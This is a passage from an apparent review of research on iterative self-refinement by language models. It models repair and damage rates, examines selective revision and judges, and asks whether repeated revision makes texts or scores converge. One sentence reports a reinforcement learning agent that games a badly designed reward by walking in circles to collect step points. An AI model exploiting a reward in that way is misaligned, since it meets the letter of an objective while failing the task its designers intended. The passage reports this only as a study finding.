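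A newer set of results makes it possible to try the formula on Self-Refine. Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, propose a method of their own, AGPV, and compare it with several older ones. They gave four models 170 competition problems each, 680 cases in all, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Self-Refine ran for up to three rounds. It repaired 17.3% of the wrong answers and damaged 4.5% of the right ones, and accuracy rose from 42.2% to 50.3%. The accounting works out:

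$$0.422 \times (1 - 0.045) + 0.578 \times 0.173 = 0.503$$

This agreement is no test of the theory, because the equation for one step is true by definition once someone has counted the repairs and the damage. A prediction comes only from assuming that the rates will stay the same. In that case the limit would be

$$\frac{0.173}{0.173 + 0.045} \approx 79\%$$

The rates are per loop, not per round, so $\alpha = 0.782$ is also per loop. At that pace, accuracy would come within one percentage point of 79% after about 15 loops, or up to 45 rounds.

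The results after each round cast doubt on that. Average accuracy across the four models rose from 42.2% to 46.0%, then 48.4%, then 50.3%, gains of 3.8, 2.4 and 1.9 points. Constant rates that produced the same total would have given gains of about 2.9, 2.7 and 2.5 points. If the real gains kept shrinking by roughly 30% a round, accuracy would level off near 55%. Three gains are too few to make that estimate reliable either, but they suggest that 79% is much too high.

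The four models also behaved very differently. In the table below, the counts of damaged answers follow from the repair rates and accuracies that Zou and colleagues report. The last column applies the formula to each model separately.

| Model | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Accuracy before and after | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 of 80 | 6 of 90 | 52.9% → 61.8% | 80% |
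| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27 of 104 | 6 of 66 | 38.8% → 51.2% | 74% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 7 of 79 | 0 of 91 | 53.5% → 57.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13 of 130 | 1 of 40 | 23.5% → 30.6% | 80% |

Qwen gained the least of any model, but the formula gives it the highest limit, 100%, because it damaged none of its 91 right answers. With no damage, any repair rate above zero eventually fixes every wrong answer. One damaged answer would have lowered the limit to 89%. A true damage rate of 3% would lower it to about 75%, and that rate could still produce no damage in 91 cases. The limit for GPT-5.6 Luna also depends on a single damaged answer, and that model gained nothing in the third round.

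Mixing easy and hard problems causes a further error. For example, a model might answer all 100 problems in a set wrongly at first. On 50 of them it has a 40% chance of repairing its answer in any round, on the other 50 it has no chance, and it never damages a right answer. In the first round it repairs 20 of the 100 answers, and the formula predicts an eventual accuracy of 100%, but accuracy can't pass 50%. The next round repairs 12 of the remaining 80, and the one after that about 7 of 68. The model hasn't changed, but the pooled repair rate falls from 20% to 15% to 11% because the easy repairs come first.

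Yang and colleagues found that the rates for Llama3-8B-Instruct stayed nearly constant from round to round. But they derived their formula for a single question, with its own rates and its own limit, and then put averages across questions into it. The result need not equal the average of the individual questions' limits. Liu and colleagues plotted five hard problems separately and found that two converged quickly to mostly right answers, two converged quickly but kept a large share of wrong ones, and one was still improving slowly after 80 rounds.

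Pooled rates also predict accuracy less well when the mix of problems changes. Reitich estimated them for a step in which one model solved an arithmetic problem again after seeing another model's worked solution. On fresh problems with the same mix of difficulty, the pooled rates predicted accuracy to within 0.8 points on average. When the test contained problems of only one level of complexity, their average error was 7.1 points, compared with 3.8 points for rates estimated separately for each level. Models may also differ in how correctable their errors are. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which are harder to correct.

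The two-state model may also fit Self-Refine poorly, because it assumes that the next result depends only on whether the current answer is right. Self-Refine gives the language model the full history, so an answer that is still wrong after two attempts at repair may not have the same chance of being corrected as one that is wrong for the first time.

### Choosing what to revise and what to keep

So far every draft has gone through the same revision, and the new version has always replaced the old. Many procedures are more selective, with some revising only the drafts that fail a check and others throwing a revision away if it looks worse. The table shows the effect of one round under these rules on five drafts with a mean score of 60 and an SD of 10. Revision moves a score halfway to the target with no random term, and every check is accurate.

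| Rule | Scores | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 45, 55, 60, 65, 75 | 60 | 10 |
| Revise all, target 70 | 57.5, 62.5, 65, 67.5, 72.5 | 65 | 5 |
| Revise all, target 50 | 47.5, 52.5, 55, 57.5, 62.5 | 55 | 5 |
| Revise only drafts below 60, target 70 | 57.5, 62.5, 60, 65, 75 | 64 | 6.0 |
| Keep the better version, target 70 | 57.5, 62.5, 65, 67.5, 75 | 65.5 | 5.8 |
| Keep the better version, target 50 | 47.5, 55, 60, 65, 75 | 60.5 | 9.3 |

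Revising only the weak drafts narrows the spread by raising the low scores, and leaves the best draft at 75. Keeping the better of each draft and its revision does the same, and also protects the drafts when the target is low. In that case, four of the five drafts stay as they were and the spread hardly changes. If the check on each revision is accurate, the mean can't fall, so a narrower spread is a better sign than it would be if every revision replaced its draft. Hammar and colleagues kept the better version.

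When answers are either right or wrong, a perfect check reduces the damage rate to zero. The formula then becomes $Acc_t = 1 - (1-r)^t(1 - Acc_0)$, which approaches 100% as revisions continue. Yang and colleagues simulated this by using the answer key to protect every right answer, and accuracy rose above the limit of ordinary revision.

Reitich draws the same contrast from Huang and colleagues' 2024 test of GPT-4 on 200 arithmetic problems. Revising every answer lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183. The totals don't show how many wrong answers were repaired, but there were only nine, so revision must have damaged between 8 and 17 right ones. When the researchers used the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, the number of right answers rose to 195, so revision repaired four.

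In ordinary use there is no answer key, so the check makes mistakes. AGPV, for example, breaks a solution into a series of claims, checks them in order with the help of tools such as Python, and has the model redo the work from the first claim that fails. If every claim passes, it returns the solution unchanged. Zou and colleagues report a repair rate of 38.7%, a damage rate of 1.7% and a final accuracy of 63.8%. These are all much better than Self-Refine's results, though on one of the models AGPV used about two and a half times as many tokens.

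52% of AGPV's outputs passed the first check, and a quarter of those were wrong. Another 35% passed a later check, and more than a third of those were wrong. Outputs that passed were not revised again, so more rounds would not have corrected these errors. Only 88 outputs were still failing when the rounds ran out, and 70 of these were wrong. Repairing all 70 would have brought accuracy to 74%. The two-state formula, with AGPV's repair and damage rates, gives a limit of 96% because it assumes that every wrong answer continues to be revised.

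A check that decides which answers to revise can also block useful revisions. Zhang trained classifiers to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the classifier selected raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on a test of causal reasoning, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the classifier had no access to the test data.

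Where no answer key or test suite exists, a judge can decide whether to keep a revision. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same language model as reviser and judge to produce better training data. The model criticises and revises an answer, then compares the new version with the old for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance. If it judges the new version better, the next round starts from that version. If not, the process ends and the old version is kept. The process can run for up to ten rounds, and in one of the comparisons an answer went through 3.4 on average.

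Cayir and colleagues compared this with a loop that revised without judging. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 preferred each loop's answers about half the time. With more rounds, it preferred the judged loop's answers in up to 72.5% of comparisons. It preferred the fifth revision to the second 81% of the time in the judged loop but only 33% of the time in the other, so later rounds without judging mostly made the answers worse by GPT-4's ratings. One task, working out the acronym for a title, had right answers, and the judged loop got 81.2% of them, compared with 74.8% for answers written from scratch.

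The judge was least dependable when its decision mattered most. Cayir and colleagues showed it the same pairs ten times in random order. It always preferred the first revision to the original answer, but its agreement with its earlier choices fell to 80% within four revisions. For the last comparison, between the version it had kept and the one it had rejected, agreement fell to nearly 50%, which is close to chance.

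If the two versions are about equally good, choosing between them at random does little harm to that answer. Random choices can still leave scores spread out, because the process stops at the first rejection. A weak draft whose first revision happens to go badly keeps its low score, even if a second attempt would have improved it, while a similar draft with better luck gets several more rounds of revision.

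## What experiments show about convergence across drafts and runs

A text can stop changing under revision without becoming more similar to other drafts of the same piece. Experiments that follow single chains of revision can therefore show that texts stop changing, but researchers have to compare chains to find out whether drafts converge.

### Texts that settle down

*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) over ten rounds. In each round, the model received the latest version of an abstract, the title of its paper and an instruction to improve the abstract's clarity, coherence, conciseness and style without changing the content. The researchers measured the edit distance between successive versions as a share of the text's length.

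At temperature 0, the first round changed 5.9% of the text on average and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the amount of change followed an exponential curve closely:

$$\Delta_t \approx 0.0585\,e^{-0.923t} + 0.007$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is the share of the text that differs between version $t$ and version $t+1$. The constant 0.7% keeps the change from reaching zero, but the part above it shrinks by about 60% each round. The linear model for scores has the same shape, with $b$ at about 0.4, although this curve describes wording and doesn't measure quality.

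The researchers counted a text as settled when two rounds in a row each changed less than 2% of the characters and less than 3% of the word count. All 50 abstracts got there in both settings, and so did 15 older abstracts from ICML 2020. A stricter test asks whether the model ever returned a text exactly as it was:

| Setting | Abstracts | Unchanged in at least one round | Mean time to first unchanged round | Unchanged in the tenth round |
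|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2025, default temperature | 50 | 94% | 4.66 | 56% |
| ICML 2025, temperature 0 | 50 | 100% | 2.60 | 92% |
| ICML 2020, temperature 0 | 15 | 100% | 3.00 | 80% |

At temperature 0, the model returned every 2025 abstract unchanged at least once, yet it changed four of the 50 again in the tenth round. If it always gave the same output for the same input, a text it had returned unchanged once would stay unchanged, so its outputs must have varied for the same input. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines described are a likely cause.

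The prompt probably explains some of the settling. Its instructions to GPT-5.5 were to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. The abstracts were also already published and presumably polished, so there may have been little to fix.

The researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare three versions of ten of the abstracts, all from the temperature 0 runs, and rate them from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings:

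| Version | Clarity | Conciseness | Scientific style | Technical fidelity | Unnecessary change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| After round 1 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| After round 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

Gemini chose the final version as the best for all ten abstracts. The final versions averaged 5.0 out of 5 for clarity, conciseness and style, so every abstract got the top mark and the scores had no spread. Style gained 0.6 points in the first round and another 0.9 over the next nine, even though the model was making only small edits by then. Those edits may have mattered more than their size suggests. But Gemini was comparing three versions with each other, and it may have spaced out its scores to match its ranking. No human experts checked the result, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

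None of this shows that different drafts of one abstract would merge, because the experiment included only one draft of each. Each abstract had its own subject and settled at its own end point. The edits were small, so merging seems unlikely. On the fitted curve, the changes over ten rounds add up to at most about 17% of the text. If two drafts of similar length differed in 60% of their characters and each changed by 17%, they would still differ in about a quarter of their characters even if every edit brought them closer together. Rough drafts might change more than published abstracts.

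### Texts that alternate

If the instruction demands a change every round, a text can keep changing indefinitely. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the paraphrase, for 15 rounds. The models tended to alternate between two wordings, though many others were possible. In one chain, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate, a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

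To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated the edit distance between each version and the one two rounds earlier, divided it by the text's length, and averaged the results over the chain. Their measure, $\tau$, is 1 minus that average, so it equals 1 if every version is identical to the one two rounds before.

For English sentences, $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama3-70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Versions two rounds apart resembled each other more than neighbouring versions did, which is evidence of a cycle. A high $\tau$ alone wouldn't prove there is one, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1.

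The cycle persisted even when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random in each round or rotated among four models. It also appeared in other tasks, including back-and-forth translation and polishing, which is the closest of them to an ordinary refinement loop. The researchers may have encouraged the cycle by generating ten candidates in each round and continuing with the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, which favours familiar wordings. The experiment also used only models from the GPT-4o generation.

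The candidates within a round grew more alike as the chains went on. They were all possible continuations of a single text, so this narrowing doesn't show that chains from different drafts approach each other.

A stopping rule that waits until two successive versions barely differ may never trigger if the chain cycles between two wordings, even if its quality stopped changing long ago. Also comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier would detect this cycle.

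### Programs that stay near their starting point

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked whether a model that repeatedly alters a program keeps finding new ones. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. At each step, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote a variant of the current program, and the researchers accepted every valid variant, regardless of how well it worked. They ran 150 chains of 300 steps each, one for each combination of 50 instruction wordings and three starting programs.

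They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", which keep the arrangement of loops and conditions but ignore details such as whether the agent turns left or right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct skeletons. A conventional method, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 per chain from the same starting programs.

The wording of the instruction mattered a great deal. Gurkan and colleagues took one starting program and ran 30 chains with each of four instructions:

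| Instruction | Distinct programs | Distinct skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |

The counts include the starting program, so an average of 1.7 skeletons means that at least a quarter of those chains never left their initial structure. They made small changes, as the prompt asked. Gurkan and colleagues call the general pattern convergence, but staying close to a starting program is different from changing toward a common form. Because all 30 chains began with the same program, even identical endings would not show that different programs had become alike.

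The number of distinct programs also varied by model. Over 300 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6, all with one skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301, with 225 skeletons. Repeated rewriting therefore doesn't always converge. The researchers ran only one chain for each combination of model and prompt, so the ranking of models is uncertain.

### Chains that start far apart

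Chains with different starting points are a better test of whether texts become more alike. In the telephone-game chains of Perez and colleagues, different human texts moved towards common levels of toxicity, positivity and reading difficulty. Gurkan and colleagues describe an experiment by Hintze and colleagues, published in 2026, in which AI systems repeatedly turned a text into an image and the image back into a text. Across 700 of these loops, the images ended up with 12 dominant motifs.

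These loops have no fixed task. Each rewrite in the telephone game depended only on the previous text, and a detail missing from an image can reappear in its description only by luck. Self-Refine gives the model the original task and all earlier drafts in every round. This may keep texts on different subjects distinct, but it could also make several drafts for the same task more alike, since they all have to satisfy that task. The telephone and image experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They also measured properties such as toxicity and subject matter, which can converge without the texts getting better or worse.

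### Score spread from round to round

To test directly whether revision narrows the spread, researchers would sample many first drafts for one prompt, put each through the same refinement loop, score every version and report the standard deviation of the scores after each round. Two studies from 2026 come close to this design, and both avoid judge noise because their scores come from measurements.

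In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used language models to write constitutive models, which predict the stress in a stretched or squeezed material. One language model, the Creator, wrote Python code for a small neural network and fitted it to laboratory data. In two of the three set-ups, another, the Inspector, checked the code against nine physical constraints and sent it back if it found a violation. The Creator then received feedback on how well its version fitted the data and proposed an improvement. It did this twice, so each run produced three versions. The score was $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

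Tacke and colleagues tried each set-up with Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.5, and repeated every combination ten times for each set of data. The results by round depended on the material:

| Material | Mean $R^2$ over the rounds | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pig skin | Rose in every round | Fell slightly |
| Brain tissue | Rose a little after the first refinement, then levelled off | Much smaller than for rubber |
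| Rubber (two sets of data) | No clear trend | Large |

The spread was large for rubber even though it was the easiest material to model. Tacke and colleagues suggest that the Creator often found an excellent solution early and used the remaining rounds to try unusual ideas. Once $R^2$ is close to 1, a new idea can lower it far more than raise it, so a few failures are enough to produce a large SD.

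Each run kept the most accurate of its three versions. The spread of these versions on rubber was close to zero in every set-up except one, where a single run was at 0.66. This narrow spread came more from choosing the best version than from revising, since the results on rubber would have been much less consistent if each run had returned its last version.

The skin result is the study's best evidence of contraction, but Tacke and colleagues compared rounds by pooling all six combinations of model and set-up, which were not equally good. Kimi without an Inspector averaged only 0.59 on skin, with an SD of 0.47, even when only the best version of each run is counted. If refinement helped the weakest combinations most, the pooled spread would fall even if the runs within each combination came no closer together. The researchers also replaced negative average scores with zero in this comparison,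 which hides part of the spread wherever the worst failures occurred.

### First drafts and their revisions compared

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) has the before-and-after comparison that the pooled results lack. In the study, language models wrote reward functions as short programs. These functions set the rewards from which a reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, and they can give extra points for progress, such as picking up a key the agent will need later. An agent then trained with each function, and the score was how often it completed its task in the last 100 attempts.

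The refinement loop tested each function in a short trial and stopped if the agent did well enough. Otherwise, the model got the trial results and a warning about the likely fault, and rewrote the function, up to three times. In the most careful comparison, Wang and colleagues trained agents with ten first drafts and with the refined versions of those drafts, using the same random seeds. The table shows the mean success rate and the SD in percentage points for two tasks in a small grid world, DoorKey and KeyCorridor.

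| Model and task | First drafts: mean | First drafts: SD | Refined: mean | Refined: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2 | 41.8 | 94.6 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 44.3 | 46.5 | 37.5 |
| Claude Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1 | 28.1 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 21.8 | 99.9 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5 | 1.6 | 99.6 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 39.9 | 77.9 | 37.4 |

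The SD fell in all six rows. The rows share tasks and random seeds, so they are not independent. If they were, and a rise was as likely as a fall, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested only the differences in means, and none of the six was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The largest falls in spread came from repairing a few drafts that had failed badly. For Opus 5 on DoorKey, a mean of 91.1 and an SD of 28.1 are possible only if nine of the ten first drafts led to success rates of about 100% and one to about 11%. Refinement fixed that one. Haiku's figures on the same task imply that about two of its ten drafts failed almost completely. This pattern matches the earlier example of revising only weak drafts. On KeyCorridor, refinement improved four of Opus 5's results and left six unchanged.

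A success rate can't exceed 100%, so a mean of 99.9% leaves almost no room for spread. In these rows, the SD fell largely because nearly every run succeeded. The two rows where the refined mean stayed well below 100% are a better test of whether refinement narrows the spread as a separate effect. In those rows, the SD fell only slightly, from 44.3 to 37.5 and from 39.9 to 37.4. With ten runs in each group, changes of that size could easily be chance. Haiku's mean also fell.

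A broader comparison in the same study covers 13 tasks, with Haiku writing all the functions. The SD was lower with refinement on six tasks and higher on seven. On UnlockPickup, a harder grid-world task, the mean rose from 15.8% to 24.3% and the SD from 7.8 to 10.3. On FetchReach, a robot-arm task, the mean rose from 7.5% to 12.8% and the SD from 2.6 to 8.0. When almost all runs start with low scores, improving only some of them widens the spread. This comparison is less strict than the paired one because the refined functions did not come from the same first drafts and the refinement prompts contained extra advice about common faults.

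### How much of the spread belongs to the draft

An agent's success also depends on luck in training, so two agents with the same reward function can get different scores. Wang and colleagues separated these sources of variance with a crossed design, training an agent with each of the 25 combinations of five reward functions and five random seeds. If some functions do well with every seed and others do badly, the variance is attributed to the functions. The residual is the variance that neither the function nor the seed explains alone, including variance from functions that work with one seed but not another.

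| Task | Share due to the function | Share due to the training seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey, almost all of the spread came from differences between functions, so a better function could remove it. On Hopper, making every function equally good would have removed only about 7% of the variance. These estimates are rough, with a 95% interval for the function's share of the variance that runs from 66% to 100% on DoorKey and from 0% to 90% on KeyCorridor. Still, they help explain why refinement narrowed the scores so much more on DoorKey than on KeyCorridor.

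Selecting between drafts can have a similar effect to diagnosing their faults. Wang and colleagues tested a procedure that wrote two functions, kept the one that did better in a trial, revised it twice using only the trial results, and trained an agent with the best version. It used as many model calls and training attempts as the refinement loop was allowed. With Haiku on DoorKey, its mean was 98.4% and its SD 2.1, compared with 94.6% and 6.3 for the loop. The difference in means could be chance. But a procedure that relied partly on selection did at least as well as the loop, so it is hard to attribute the narrow spread to detailed feedback.

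### A narrowing across different problems

Some studies report a narrower spread across answers to different problems, not across repeated answers to the same problem. *JAF* (Garg, Cheezum and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 315 servers and other cloud components with settings that a security scanner had flagged as risky. For each component, the model had to work out which software needed those settings, then criticise and revise its answer for five or ten rounds. In the ordinary loop, each critique covered one answer. In the paper's proposed version, Judge Agent Forest, each critique also covered answers about eight other components and could point out inconsistencies between them.

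The same model decided ten times whether to accept each final answer, comparing it with a different set of other answers each time. The answer's score was the fraction of those ten times that the model accepted it. After five rounds of the ordinary loop, many answers scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Five more rounds raised the average score but left a wide spread. With Judge Agent Forest, most answers already scored close to 1 after five rounds, and the spread was smaller.

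The study had only one final answer per machine, so it measured spread across prompts and can't show whether several answers about the same machine would have become more alike. Each machine's ten verdicts were on the same answer, with only the judge's context varying, so the narrower spread among them is a fall in judge noise.

Some of the narrowing would follow from a higher average alone. If a judge accepts an answer half the time, the share of acceptances in ten verdicts varies by chance with an SD of 16 percentage points. If it accepts the answer 95% of the time, the SD is 7 points. The scoring may also have favoured Judge Agent Forest, because the judge compared answers in the same way as the critiques that had shaped them. Garg and colleagues had no answer key, so they could not check whether the accepted answers were right.

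### How alike first drafts already are

Revision can only remove differences that exist in the first drafts, and for open-ended requests these drafts often have very similar content. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They sampled at temperature 1.0 and excluded only the least likely tokens. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the answers to each request were.

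In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Jiang and colleagues point out that the random-pair figure is only a guide to the scale, because random pairs usually answer different requests and answers to the same request are bound to share a topic. A better baseline would be the similarity between 50 people's answers to the same request.

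When Jiang and colleagues plotted all the answers from the 25 models, they found two main clusters, a larger one centred on the metaphor of time as a river and a smaller one on time as a weaver. Raising the temperature to 2.0, with a sampling method designed to keep the text coherent, reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Using a second model as the critic or reviser may therefore add less variety than hoped. That would be consistent with the paraphrasing results, where rotating among four models failed to break the cycle.

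Outputs with similar content can receive different scores. Fifty metaphors that compare time to a river can range from fresh to clumsy, and their embeddings may not reflect the difference. In a program, a single line can determine the outcome. One of the reward functions in Wang and colleagues' study gave the agent 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles to collect these points, and completed its task about 5% of the time.

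## Why some quality dimensions converge and others do not

A single revision can make a set of essays almost equally cohesive while leaving them about as uneven in overall quality as before. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, found both results in one collection of 1,375 student essays. Just over half of the essays explained the advantages of limiting car use, and the rest argued about whether the US Electoral College works. GPT-5-mini revised each essay once under each of three prompts:

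| Prompt | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Improve the essay, keeping its topic and general direction |
| Structural | Strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and connect the paragraphs more logically, keeping the student's perspective and main arguments |
| Delegative | Rewrite the essay on the same topic "in your own way", restructuring it freely |

For comparison, the model also wrote 1,375 essays on the same topics from scratch. GPT-5 scored every essay three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.

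Essays were scored from 1 to 6 for overall quality and from 1 to 5 on five aspects of structure. Cohesion is how logically the sentences and paragraphs connect. Structural originality is how far an essay departs from standard essay structures, so it doesn't measure whether the ideas are new. Argument depth is the number of reasoning steps between evidence and claims. Perspective plurality is how many viewpoints an essay considers and how well it combines them. Abstract–concrete movement is how often and how purposefully an essay switches between general claims and examples. The table gives the mean scores, with SDs in brackets.

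| Dimension | Student essays | Minimal | Structural | Delegative | Written from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 2.64 (0.47) | 4.09 (0.22) | 3.99 (0.26) | 4.15 (0.26) | 4.11 (0.30) |
| Structural originality | 1.51 (0.49) | 1.74 (0.39) | 2.28 (0.41) | 1.87 (0.34) | 2.01 (0.11) |
| Argument depth | 2.13 (0.27) | 3.04 (0.20) | 3.36 (0.37) | 3.05 (0.19) | 3.37 (0.35) |
| Perspective plurality | 1.62 (0.51) | 1.97 (0.58) | 3.43 (0.52) | 2.07 (0.62) | 2.51 (0.58) |
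| Abstract–concrete movement | 2.84 (0.39) | 3.37 (0.45) | 3.53 (0.46) | 3.37 (0.44) | 3.76 (0.35) |
| Overall quality | 2.69 (0.47) | 4.55 (0.44) | 4.23 (0.35) | 4.74 (0.38) | 4.34 (0.41) |

Revision raised the average on every dimension, but variance fell in some cases and rose in others. Depending on the prompt, the variance of cohesion fell by 68% to 78% and that of structural originality by 29% to 52%, while the variance of abstract–concrete movement rose by 31% to 41%. The variance of perspective plurality rose by 30% under the minimal prompt and 46% under the delegative one, but its 4% rise under the structural prompt could be chance. The variance of argument depth fell by about half under the minimal and delegative prompts and rose by 89% under the structural one.

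A drop in judge noise is unlikely to explain the result for cohesion. When GPT-5 scored the same essay's cohesion three times, the standard deviation averaged only about 3% of the mean, so noise made up little of the original spread.

### Improvement without contraction

Under the minimal prompt, mean overall quality rose by 1.86 points, about four times the original SD, but the spread narrowed only slightly. The SD fell from 0.47 to 0.44, a 12% drop in variance. Revision may have added a similar amount to every essay, so that the better ones stayed ahead, or it may have removed the old differences and created new ones of about the same size. The SDs are compatible with either account, and the correlation between each essay's scores before and after revision would help distinguish them.

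Comparing the three prompts gives another reason not to treat a narrow spread as a sign of quality. The revised essays from the structural prompt had the smallest SD for overall quality (0.35) but also the lowest mean (4.23).

Perspective plurality improved on average while its spread grew. This could happen if the model develops viewpoints already in an essay but seldom adds new ones, because an essay with the beginnings of a second viewpoint would then gain more than an essay with only one. The averages don't show whether this happened.

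This setting differs from a loop in which a model refines its own drafts. Different students wrote the essays, so the starting spread included differences in their ability. GPT-5-mini's own essays varied less in cohesion to begin with (SD 0.30). The essays also went through only one round of revision, with no separate critique. Inoshita and colleagues suggest that students who accept some edits and reject others might preserve more variety, but that longer exchanges with a model might bring their essays closer together.

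Another limitation is that the judge, GPT-5, belongs to the same family as the model that revised the essays. The researchers leave a comparison with expert human ratings to future work. None of the six dimensions measured factual correctness, so a revised essay could misdescribe how the Electoral College works and still score well for cohesion, depth and originality.

### A default level for style

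For cohesion, the best-supported explanation is that the model has a usual way of connecting sentences and paragraphs, and applies it to whatever essay it gets. Inoshita and colleagues divided the student essays into thirds by their original cohesion and followed each third under the minimal prompt:

| Original cohesion | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 2.09 | 4.07 |
| Middle third | 2.92 | 4.09 |
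| Highest third | 3.49 | 4.12 |

The gap between the lowest and highest thirds shrank from 1.40 points to 0.05. In the linear model from earlier, this corresponds to a target level of about 4.1 and a $b$ of about 0.04, so about 4% of an essay's distance from the target remained after one round. Regression toward the mean could make the thirds look somewhat closer than they were, but it can't explain why all three rose to about 4.1. GPT-5-mini's own essays averaged 4.11 for cohesion, which is further evidence that this model writes at a level of about 4.1.

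So little of the old difference is left that the remaining SD of 0.22 must come almost entirely from new variation and judge noise. A second round under the same prompt would therefore probably not narrow the spread much further. If the model revised its own essays and they also ended with an SD of 0.22, the variance in cohesion would fall by only about 46%, compared with 78% for the student essays. Both predictions assume that later rounds and other drafts behave like the one round the researchers tested.

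Originality scores also converged, but here the best essays got worse. The 34 essays that scored at least 2.5 fell from an average of 2.86 to 2.05, while the 505 at the bottom of the scale rose from 1.00 to 1.72. Part of this movement was probably regression toward the mean, and an essay with the lowest possible score can only stay there or rise. Still, both groups ended close to 2.01, the average for the model's own essays.

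Editing of scientific abstracts fits the same explanation. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that language models could raise the lowest-scoring abstracts to the mean, while the highest-scoring ones often gained nothing or got worse. When the researchers limited the models to edits closer in size to human ones, the weakest abstracts improved less. In the linear model, smaller edits leave more of the original distance from the target, so they preserve strengths as well as weaknesses.

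Style may converge more easily than content because a model can use the same connectives and paragraph order for almost any subject. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, cites Sourati and colleagues, who analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made texts more alike while the core content stayed the same.

Inoshita and colleagues propose a more general rule, that AI standardises lower-order features, such as links between paragraphs, more than higher-order ones, such as weighing several viewpoints. Their results support this only in part. The variance of cohesion fell by 59% to 81% on the car essays and 64% to 79% on the Electoral College essays, and the spread of originality also narrowed on both topics. But the spread of abstract–concrete movement widened on the car essays and narrowed slightly on the Electoral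 College essays, while the spread of perspective plurality hardly changed on the car essays and widened on the Electoral College essays. With only two topics, it is hard to know whether revision has a typical effect on either of these last two dimensions.

### The instructions in the prompt

The target level also depends on the prompt. Perspective plurality rose to 3.43 under the structural prompt, the only one that requested counterarguments, compared with 1.97 and 2.07 under the other two. The model's own essays averaged 2.51, so revision was not limited to the model's usual level.

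Inoshita and colleagues combined the five structural dimensions and measured the distances between the groups' average essays. The revised essays were closer to the model's own essays than to the students', but did not lie exactly on the line between the two groups. The researchers interpret this as human and AI contributions combining into a new kind of structure. The departure from the line was largest under the structural prompt, where the requested counterarguments may be a simpler explanation.

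Argument depth is the only dimension whose spread clearly narrowed under some prompts and widened under another. The researchers think this is because a vague request lets the model apply one template to every essay, while a specific request makes it respond to each essay's content. In one essay they followed, the minimal revision polished the prose and raised its depth from 2.0 to 2.7, while the structural revision added a clear thesis, more layers of reasoning and rebuttals, and raised it to 4.0. This example illustrates how the prompts raise depth by different amounts, but a single essay can't explain a change in spread.

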